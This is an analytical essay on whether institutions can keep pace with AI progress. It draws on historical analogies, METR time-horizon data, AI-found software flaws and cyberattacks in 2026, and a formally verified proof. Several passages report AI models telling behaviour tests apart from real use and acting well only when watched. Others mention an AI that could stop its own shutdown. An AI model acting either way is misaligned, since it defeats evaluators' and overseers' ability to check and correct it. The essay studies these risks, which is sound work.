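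Parliament limited the hours of mill apprentices in 1802 but left enforcement to unpaid visitors appointed by magistrates, and mill owners widely ignored the law. Parliament did not create professional factory inspectors until 1833, 62 years after Cromford Mill opened, and it provided for just four. The same law banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. Inspectors had trouble enforcing this because England had no civil registration of births until 1837, so doctors had to judge a child's age by appearance. In 1847 Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day.

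Parliament used ordinary means, statutes and a small budget, so the case counts against a difference in kind. Britain as a whole adapted, and later generations had better lives. But the reforms came too late for many of the people who lived through the change, including children who had already lost fingers or their health, and Parliament could not undo that harm.

Workers' leverage and the slow pace of change may not carry over to AI. Mill owners needed workers, so strikes and campaigns for shorter hours had some force even though most workers could not vote. Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing this kind of leverage. If a century of change were compressed into a decade, 62 years of industrial change would take about six, but Parliament took 14 years just to get from the 1833 law to the ten-hour limit.

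### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, chemists raised the explosive power of a kilogram of explosive from roughly half that of TNT to twice that. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, though it found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

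Grace suggests several reasons for the jump: fission was a new source of energy, a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the project. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant argues that people overrate the role of physics, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the achievement, though another disagrees. If production did matter that much, it helps explain why other countries could not copy the bomb quickly, and why some people see controls on nuclear materials as a model for AI.

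No existing institution could restrain a country that had the atomic bomb. The United States proposed international control in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. That same year, before governments had dealt with the bomb itself, the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, which cut delivery time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Governments opened the non-proliferation treaty for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, and the two superpowers first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972.

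The nuclear buildup was partly reversible. The world had around 70,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now. But nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make them, and treaties can lapse, as the last one limiting American and Russian long-range weapons did in February 2026. A full-scale nuclear war might have destroyed the institutions needed to recover from it.

It is hard to say how much of the 81 years without another nuclear attack is due to adequate institutions and how much to luck. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. The long record is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the chance of an attack had been 2% every year, there would still have been a 19% chance of getting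 through all 81 years without one.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell too fast for anyone to intervene. According to the official investigation's summary, reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a mutual fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts at 2:32 p.m. The contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, were tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier one of that size had taken the same fund more than five hours.

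High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This made the market look busy, so the fund's program sold faster, even though real buyers had almost disappeared.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. But the disruption had already spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems had shut down automatically, and with so few firms left trading, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

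American exchanges already had an older safeguard, market-wide trading halts, which they had introduced in 1988 after the crash of the previous October. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New 'Circuit Breakers' for Stock Trading* describes how the halts were first used in 1997, when the Dow Jones index fell by only 7.2%. The limits were too sensitive because regulators had set them in points and had not raised them enough as the index more than quadrupled. Regulators then switched to percentages, starting at 10%, but this was too high to help in 2010. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* notes that the crash that year was not deep enough to trigger a halt.

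The response to the crash came at several very different speeds.

| Time after the crash | Response |
|---|---|
| Seconds | An automatic pause steadies the futures market |
| Hours | Exchanges agree to cancel the most extreme trades |
| Six weeks | Exchanges begin halting individual shares that move 10% in five minutes |
| Nearly five months | Regulators publish their full explanation |
| Two years | Regulators approve limits on how far a share price can move |
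| 14 years | A database for tracking trades across all markets is fully working |

Exchanges could undo much of the damage. In *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*, Schapiro (2010), who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, told senators that the exchanges had cancelled more than 20,000 trades in 326 securities. They cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price, a cut-off she acknowledged they had chosen after the trades took place. Sales at half the 2:40 p.m. price were therefore not cancelled.

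The later limits are more precise. Most large companies' shares may trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues, 2012, *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*). If the price stays at the limit for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

Understanding the crash took much longer than stopping it. Regulators blamed the delay on their outdated records, and within three weeks the SEC proposed a single database. According to a Sherwood News article on the finished database, the SEC left the design to exchanges and industry bodies, which had reason to go slowly because they might have to pay for it. Thousands of firms also had to synchronise their clocks. Sherwood News also reports that the official explanation of the crash turned out to be wrong. Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data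 Older than Three Years* (2026) reports that the SEC approved cuts to the database in March 2026 to save money.

The safeguards also caused problems. On 24 August 2015, during a worldwide fall in share prices, they halted trading 1,278 times in 327 exchange-traded products, which are funds traded like shares. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that an SEC study attributed some of the turmoil to trading rules and opening procedures.

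The flash crash is the closest precedent for the overload reading, and on the whole it is encouraging. Officials did not have to think as fast as the computers, because engineers had already built a mechanism to halt trading. But stock markets are unusually easy to stop and reverse. An exchange can close for five seconds with almost no disruption, and it has a record of every trade it might need to cancel. Hospitals cannot pause patient care in this way, and nobody can take back a recipe for a virus once it has leaked.

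### Collingridge's dilemma

The British academic David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change early on, when people cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Several workers who made the compound died within a few years, but American health officials had little evidence about the much smaller doses that everyone else would breathe, and they allowed it to stay on sale. By the time researchers had shown that those doses harmed children, carmakers and refineries had spent decades designing around lead. The United States banned leaded petrol for ordinary cars in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped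 in 2021.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer choices that would be easy to reverse if they proved wrong. For an agency using AI, that might mean keeping enough trained staff to do the work without it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's later effects are hard to predict early on. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They therefore see no need to plan now for whatever follows advanced AI. The second half of the dilemma is a reason not to wait, because hospitals and armies might already depend on AI by the time its later effects became clear. Still, the resilience they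 recommend is close to Collingridge's own advice, because it would be useful whichever forecast proved right.

The dilemma is mainly about dependence, which takes time to build up. After a very fast take-off, few organisations would yet rely on the new system, and switching it off might cause little disruption. The danger then would be that the system, or its owner, could stop anyone from switching it off, which none of the technologies above could do by itself.

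### Thirteen kinds of precedent

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay from January 2026, lists thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and matches each with cases from history, business and biology. For example, it compares AI that turns on its makers with the Praetorian Guard, who protected Roman emperors but also murdered some of them and once auctioned the throne. The essay, written with extensive help from AI, is meant to show that these fears extend patterns that have already done serious harm.

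The best examples show why a technology already in use can be hard to correct. The internet directs traffic between networks using a protocol from 1989, whose designers assumed that the networks could trust one another. One mistake can cut off a whole country, but engineers can only patch the protocol, because switching it off would stop the internet. Similarly, OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o but brought it back after users who had grown attached to the model protested. People kept both systems running because they relied on them or liked them, without either system having to resist.

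The essay is much weaker evidence of how likely such failures are, because it collects only failures. AI Impacts also chose promising cases, but it reported the ones that turned out to be smooth. The essay includes the Praetorians but omits the Swiss Guard, who have protected popes since 1506 without ever seizing the papacy, so readers can't tell from it how often hired soldiers betray their employers.

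The essay also leaves out how some of its examples ended. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it, which the essay uses to illustrate AI that behaves well only when someone is watching. But university researchers found the excess pollution by testing cars on the road, and regulators then forced the company to recall them. The full account is evidence for both sides, since the company fooled its overseers for years before people using a different test caught it.

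The essay also does little to separate superintelligence from advanced AI. It says that Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire with local allies and only modest advantages in information and coordination. If modest advantages are enough, advanced AI could be just as dangerous as superintelligence. The essay replies that superintelligence would have a far larger advantage. That is true by definition, but the essay's cases do not show that institutions fail more often as the advantage grows. Testing that would require comparing conquests with failed invasions and measuring the invader's advantage in each.

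### What an analogy can establish

The flash crash shows that institutions can sometimes control events that happen faster than people can think, and the Praetorians show that whoever pays a guard does not always control it. Each case is enough to disprove a sweeping claim to the contrary, but neither lets us estimate how likely institutions are to control superintelligence.

The choice of historical cases can also presuppose an answer. People operated the mills, the bombs and the trading programs, so the law could act on people. Even in the flash crash, where nobody directed each trade, regulators could interview the firms and change the rules for them. Narayanan and Kapoor find these cases relevant because they regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control. Someone who expects AI to pursue plans of its own will find conquerors and mercenaries more relevant. But the Aztecs had no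 part in shaping the Spanish, and emperors could not test their guards' loyalty in thousands of simulations before hiring them. No historical case combines an agent more capable than people with makers who could shape and inspect it first.

Historical records can also overstate how often societies survive shocks, because collapsed societies may be less likely to leave records. Suppose that half of all societies survive a certain kind of shock, and that 90% of the survivors leave usable records but only 10% of those that collapse do. Historians working from those records would then estimate a survival rate of 90% instead of 50%. If a disaster killed everyone, no historians would be left to record it, so historians would always find a 100% survival rate for such disasters, however high the risk had been.

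The historical record can also be biased towards disaster. Historians write more about wars and collapses than about routine prevention, such as a factory inspector having a loose guard rail repaired, and *Precedents for the Unprecedented* draws on that more dramatic record. Near misses avoid part of the problem because the people involved live to describe them, though they may not be free to do so. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's false alarm secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s.

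## Measurements of AI progress and whether the trend has broken

AI Impacts measured jumps in past technologies by how many years of earlier progress they equalled, and researchers can look for jumps in AI in much the same way. On a graph where each unit of height is a doubling, steady exponential growth makes a straight line. If growth speeds up, the line gets steeper. A one-off jump makes a vertical step, after which the line may continue at its old slope. Regulators can plan for steady growth but would have no warning of a jump. Most current data suggest that growth has sped up, especially on work that a computer can check.

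### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known data come from METR, the non-profit whose time horizons Tadepalli used. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. The tasks are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a program can score. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating.

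METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. A simple curve of this kind is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵏ)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *H* is the time horizon and *k* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is 50%. Suppose *H* is 27 hours and *k* is 1, an invented value. The model would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A hospital that needs 99% reliability would therefore get much less from this model than the headline figure suggests. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

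The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long an AI system can work on its own. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The human times are also longer than an experienced employee would need, because METR's professionals come to each task with little background, as a new freelancer would.

A large amount of work doesn't count as a long task if it can be split up. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could do them at once. Much of an institution's workload can be split up in the same way. A tax office may have a million returns to check, none of which takes more than an hour, so AI could flood the office with returns or help to clear them without having a long time horizon.

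### A faster exponential

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. At the earlier rate of doubling every seven months, it would grow a little over threefold a year.

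METR has struggled to find tasks that are hard enough. In January 2026 it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because so few tasks were that long.

With so few long tasks, noise can look like a jump. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the longest horizon in January was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, scored about 12 hours. That gain would have taken almost nine months at the old rate, so by AI Impacts' method it was a jump of roughly six months, far too short for the group to call large. Even that jump is doubtful, because the new model's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

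Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, then wrote in March that this already seemed much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to the original forecast, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% throughout, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every model equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress. The slope could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler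 did not have the data to check.

Other measurements show acceleration too. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets feedback. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

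Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark a model's practice attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. Much of what institutions do, such as deciding whether a witness is honest, has no automatic marking.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is another measurement of progress, and it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. If it raised that probability to one half, its loss would fall to 0.69.

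In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured with its own code as the unseen text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* used the data to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. At that pace, loss falls as much in about seven months as it did in those four years.

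Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown. If each tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss by 10%, a loss of 1 would fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then about 0.73, with a smaller gain each time. Faster progress therefore suggests that OpenAI found better methods or data, or increased its computing power much more quickly than before.

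This is the strongest sign of a break in any of the data, but less than a year of results is too little to tell a new trend from a large one-off gain spread over several models. Loss is also only indirectly related to usefulness. A model might predict OpenAI's code better because it had trained on more similar code, which would not make it better at running a hospital. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics.

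### Research work inside the laboratories

OpenAI also published figures on its employees' actual work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

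A success rate of 46% on such tasks suggests a time horizon of just under three hours, about a tenth of METR's longest. The growth rate looks closer to METR's. On the curve above, with *k* at 1, the rise from 23% to 46% implies that the horizon nearly tripled in seven months, doubling about every four and a half months. This estimate is rough, partly because researchers may give agents harder tasks as their trust grows.

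Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work undermines the most dramatic forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's results. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

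If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap represents only about 18 months of progress. Real research would then follow the same path with that delay, which would give institutions more time to prepare but would not spare them the change. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continued for several years, the forecasts would be wrong about more than when the change arrives. However, four months of data from one company is weak evidence.

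Tests of judgement support Naam's general point. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at designing tests. METR rated recent models "borderline above the bar", compared with clearly below it a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

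Anthropic's data show the same contrast. In one test, it asks a model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Its best model achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and a newer one, Mythos Preview, achieved about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But people had set the goal and the scoring method in advance, and deciding what is worth doing is a large part of research.

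Anthropic tested that kind of judgement using records of its researchers working with AI on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the AI or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Mythos Preview's idea 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

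Testing only the moments when the researcher made a mistake favors the model. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If researchers go wrong at a share *q* of moments, AI would win 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) of all comparisons, which is more than half only if *q* is above about 68%.

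These results show that AI could be a useful adviser, but not that it had better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. A researcher who can recognise a good suggestion gains from every one that is better than their own. The improvement from 51% to 64% is meaningful because both models were tested on the same moments.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The clearest evidence would come from comparing researchers who have better AI with researchers who have worse AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older model achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment rules out the possibility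 that better researchers chose the better model. But the trial was a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure.

METR has also examined Anthropic as a whole. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main conclusion, that AI capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

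Whether AI progress looks like a jump or a steeper trend depends on which models the observer counts. Mowshowitz notes that someone who considered only public models could see a single step when Mythos appeared and no other change of pace. That account fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company, which would be an ordinary use of a legislature's powers.

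Faster research would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI has to do the work of more researchers, that work has to add to research even when computing power grows no faster, and the extra research has to produce better AI. Davidson now thinks the first effect is much stronger than he had believed. The twofold acceleration also rules out the strictest theories about computing bottlenecks, since growth in the supply of chips had not sped up. But a shortage of chips could still slow progress later, and Davidson thinks the loop may or may not produce an intelligence explosion.

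Davidson adds that even without an explosion, fully automating AI research would make AI progress two to three times faster, "and we can't handle that". This is the plainest form of the overload reading, but none of the measurements Davidson discusses can support it, since they all concern what happens inside AI companies.

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and called it a substantial step forward on checkable tasks. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

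### Sudden passes on a gradual climb

Pass-or-fail tests can make gradual progress look like a break. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range takes 32 steps to complete. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. A test that counted only complete attacks would have shown the success rate jumping from zero to 30% with one new model.

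AISI reported an even sharper change in December 2026, when two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. Readers can't tell from a pass rate alone whether ability jumped or rose gradually past the level needed to pass, so evaluators who want to give governments early warning also need to publish partial progress.

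Steady progress can still cross a dangerous threshold, such as the ability to break into a bank's network, but officials can see the threshold coming if they measure the trend correctly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could do was doubling every eight months. Three months later it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An agency that had planned around the first estimate would have expected a fourfold increase in 16 months, whereas the second implied a more than tenfold increase.

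The December test also had no active defenders, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access than AISI intended. The result is good evidence of what the models can do to an undefended network, but the success of a real attack also depends on what the defenders do.

### From capability to consequences

Narayanan expects people to keep the work that connects one task to the next. If they do, AI could automate every task they can list without causing a discontinuity. In a September 2026 note, he made an exception for self-improvement without human involvement, which he thought could break human control. Naam's data on real work are consistent with the first part of this argument, since AI has left a good deal for OpenAI's and Google's researchers to do. The exception is harder to test in advance because, until a company removes people from the process, its records can show only how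 much they still contribute.

Anthropic takes recursive self-improvement seriously, but writes that achieving it "alone does not suggest an immediate change" in how industry, societies or markets work. AI capabilities could therefore break from their trend without immediately affecting society. A model's time horizon could go from one day to one month without courts receiving more cases, if few people used the model for anything that led to a lawsuit. Caseloads could also rise after AI stopped improving, if many more people adopted existing models.

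Measurements could also become less useful to institutions as AI improves. A November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes a study covering 19 tests of whether models behave as their developers intend and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a situation looked fake. A model that recognises a test of its behaviour might behave well only during the test. That would make it harder for regulators to find faults, whether AI was improving in jumps or smoothly.

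Anthropic gives one figure for the load that AI places on others. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, recorded about a billion saved changes to code in 2025. By the middle of 2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Its chief operating officer said the company was "pushing incredibly hard" to add capacity. GitHub can do much of that by buying or renting more computers, but a court with fourteen times as many cases would need more judges or simpler procedures, either of which usually requires legislation.

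## How institutions coped with AI in 2026

In 2026, AI suddenly increased the workload of GitHub, volunteers who maintain free software, a privacy regulator, a standards agency and the people who check mathematical proofs. Their experience is a partial test of the overload reading, but only for advanced AI, since none of the systems involved was a superintelligence.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

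In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its model Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. Within a month this had uncovered more than ten thousand serious flaws, and repairing them became the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several of the organisations were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

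The strain was worst in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic or an outside security firm usually reproduces it, reassesses its severity and writes it up in detail. They had assessed 1,752 of the flaws. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. That is a good record for an automated tool, but a maintainer who treated every warning as an emergency would be wrong more than a third of the time.

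By 22 May maintainers had received reports of 530 serious flaws and had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers, already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the totals for flaws of all severities at 1,596 reported and 97 fixed, or 6%.

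These numbers make the backlog look somewhat worse than it was. By convention, maintainers have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public, and most of that time had not yet passed. Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers released unannounced. It reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it does not yet include the slowest repairs. If maintainers patched 75 serious flaws a month (a hypothetical rate), they would need about 17 months to patch the 455 still open and the 827 on the way.

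Companies that owned the code fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using a different Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though Anthropic does not give their severity. A company can tell its staff to drop other work, whereas a volunteer may have a day job and first learns of a flaw from a stranger's confidential report.

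Large open-source projects can also fix flaws faster. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand flaws in October. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave that figure in a speech covered by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. AI made cases enter the queue described earlier faster almost everywhere, but it helped close them faster mainly where there were enough people to do the repairs.

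### Attacks on familiar weaknesses

Japan has unusually timely figures on data breaches, because companies must tell its Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering one. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts September's total at 303, so the daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in those 16 days of October. Those 16 days brought two-thirds as many reports as the whole previous fiscal year.

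The number of attacks may have risen less than the number of reports, because one attack on a cloud provider can expose data belonging to many companies, which must each file a report. The count leaves out banks and telecommunications firms, though. Nippon.com writes that many of the breaches are "thought" to involve AI tools, but the commission has not said how many did.

The Japanese government reacted quickly. In October it legalised what it calls active cyber defence, which lets officials break into servers that hackers use. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised further measures at an emergency meeting of ministers (Japan Today, *Takaichi vows swift response to wave of cyberattacks*) and announced them on 6 November. The package cost 10 billion yen, about $63 million (ABC News, *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks*, 2026). It created one team of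 experts to look for weaknesses using AI and another to help companies in the first hours after an attack.

Three weeks is fast for a government, but if breaches continued at the early October rate, companies would have filed about 1,100 more reports between the end of the count and the announcement. Rescue teams also cannot take back personal data once criminals have copied it. Money was only part of the problem. Experts cited in News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* blamed slow decisions inside Japanese organisations for letting the damage spread. The commission's figures end on 16 October, so they cannot show whether the package helped.

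British officials said on 3 November that experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements are compatible because the attackers were mostly exploiting old weaknesses. The NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses was new, that the AI tools gave attackers no new abilities, and that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

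The tools were dangerous because they were cheap, fast and thorough. Suppose a company has secured all but two of the 200 accounts and servers that outsiders can reach. An attacker with time to try ten at random has about a 10% chance of finding a weak one, while a program that tries all 200 will find both. The company's security is no longer good enough, even though it has not become worse.

This is evidence against the ability reading, at least for the attacks of 2026, because defenders understood the attacks and knew how to stop them. It is much weaker evidence about the overload reading, because although a good remedy exists, hundreds of thousands of organisations would each have to apply it. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

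The NCSC's tone changed within a week. On 1 December, after AISI published its latest cyber tests, the agency posted *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours. The post is consistent with the earlier finding, which concerned attacks that had already taken place. But advice based on criminals' attacks in October may not protect anyone from attacks using models that become cheap the following spring.

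### When repairs cause outages

Installing patches within hours carries its own risk. Between 11 and 17 November, outages struck Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected a coordinated attack or runaway AI. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

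AI did contribute indirectly to at least one of these outages. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, expects many more such outages in the coming months.

If one patch in a thousand causes an outage (an invented figure), an organisation that installs 50 a month will have an outage about every 20 months. If it installs 500 a month, it will have one about every two months, even if it tests each patch as carefully as before. If it tests less carefully to keep up, outages will be more frequent still. A security team therefore has to choose between leaving a known flaw open for longer and risking an outage caused by its own patch. More testers or better automatic tests would ease that choice.

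The November outages did limited damage because people could restore the services within hours or days. Aviation can also fail safely because controllers can keep aircraft on the ground, much as an exchange can halt trading.

### A proof too long to read

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 reported in *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish it.

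Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, Lean's community certified it as correct.

The community could move so fast because Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four criteria for trusting such proofs on 12 November, eight days before this one appeared. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through them. First, the statement has to be right, because a computer can also verify a proof of the wrong theorem. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined. Second, the code has to compile, and dozens of people compiled it and got identical results.

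The third criterion guards against a hidden change, such as an altered definition buried in millions of lines. The community wrote a separate file containing only the statement from Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that. The checking program might also have a bug. According to *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 新智元, Lean's official checker once had a bug that affected its reliability, and its developers fixed it within four hours of learning of it. So people ran several different checkers on the proof. One took under 28 minutes and another just over three.

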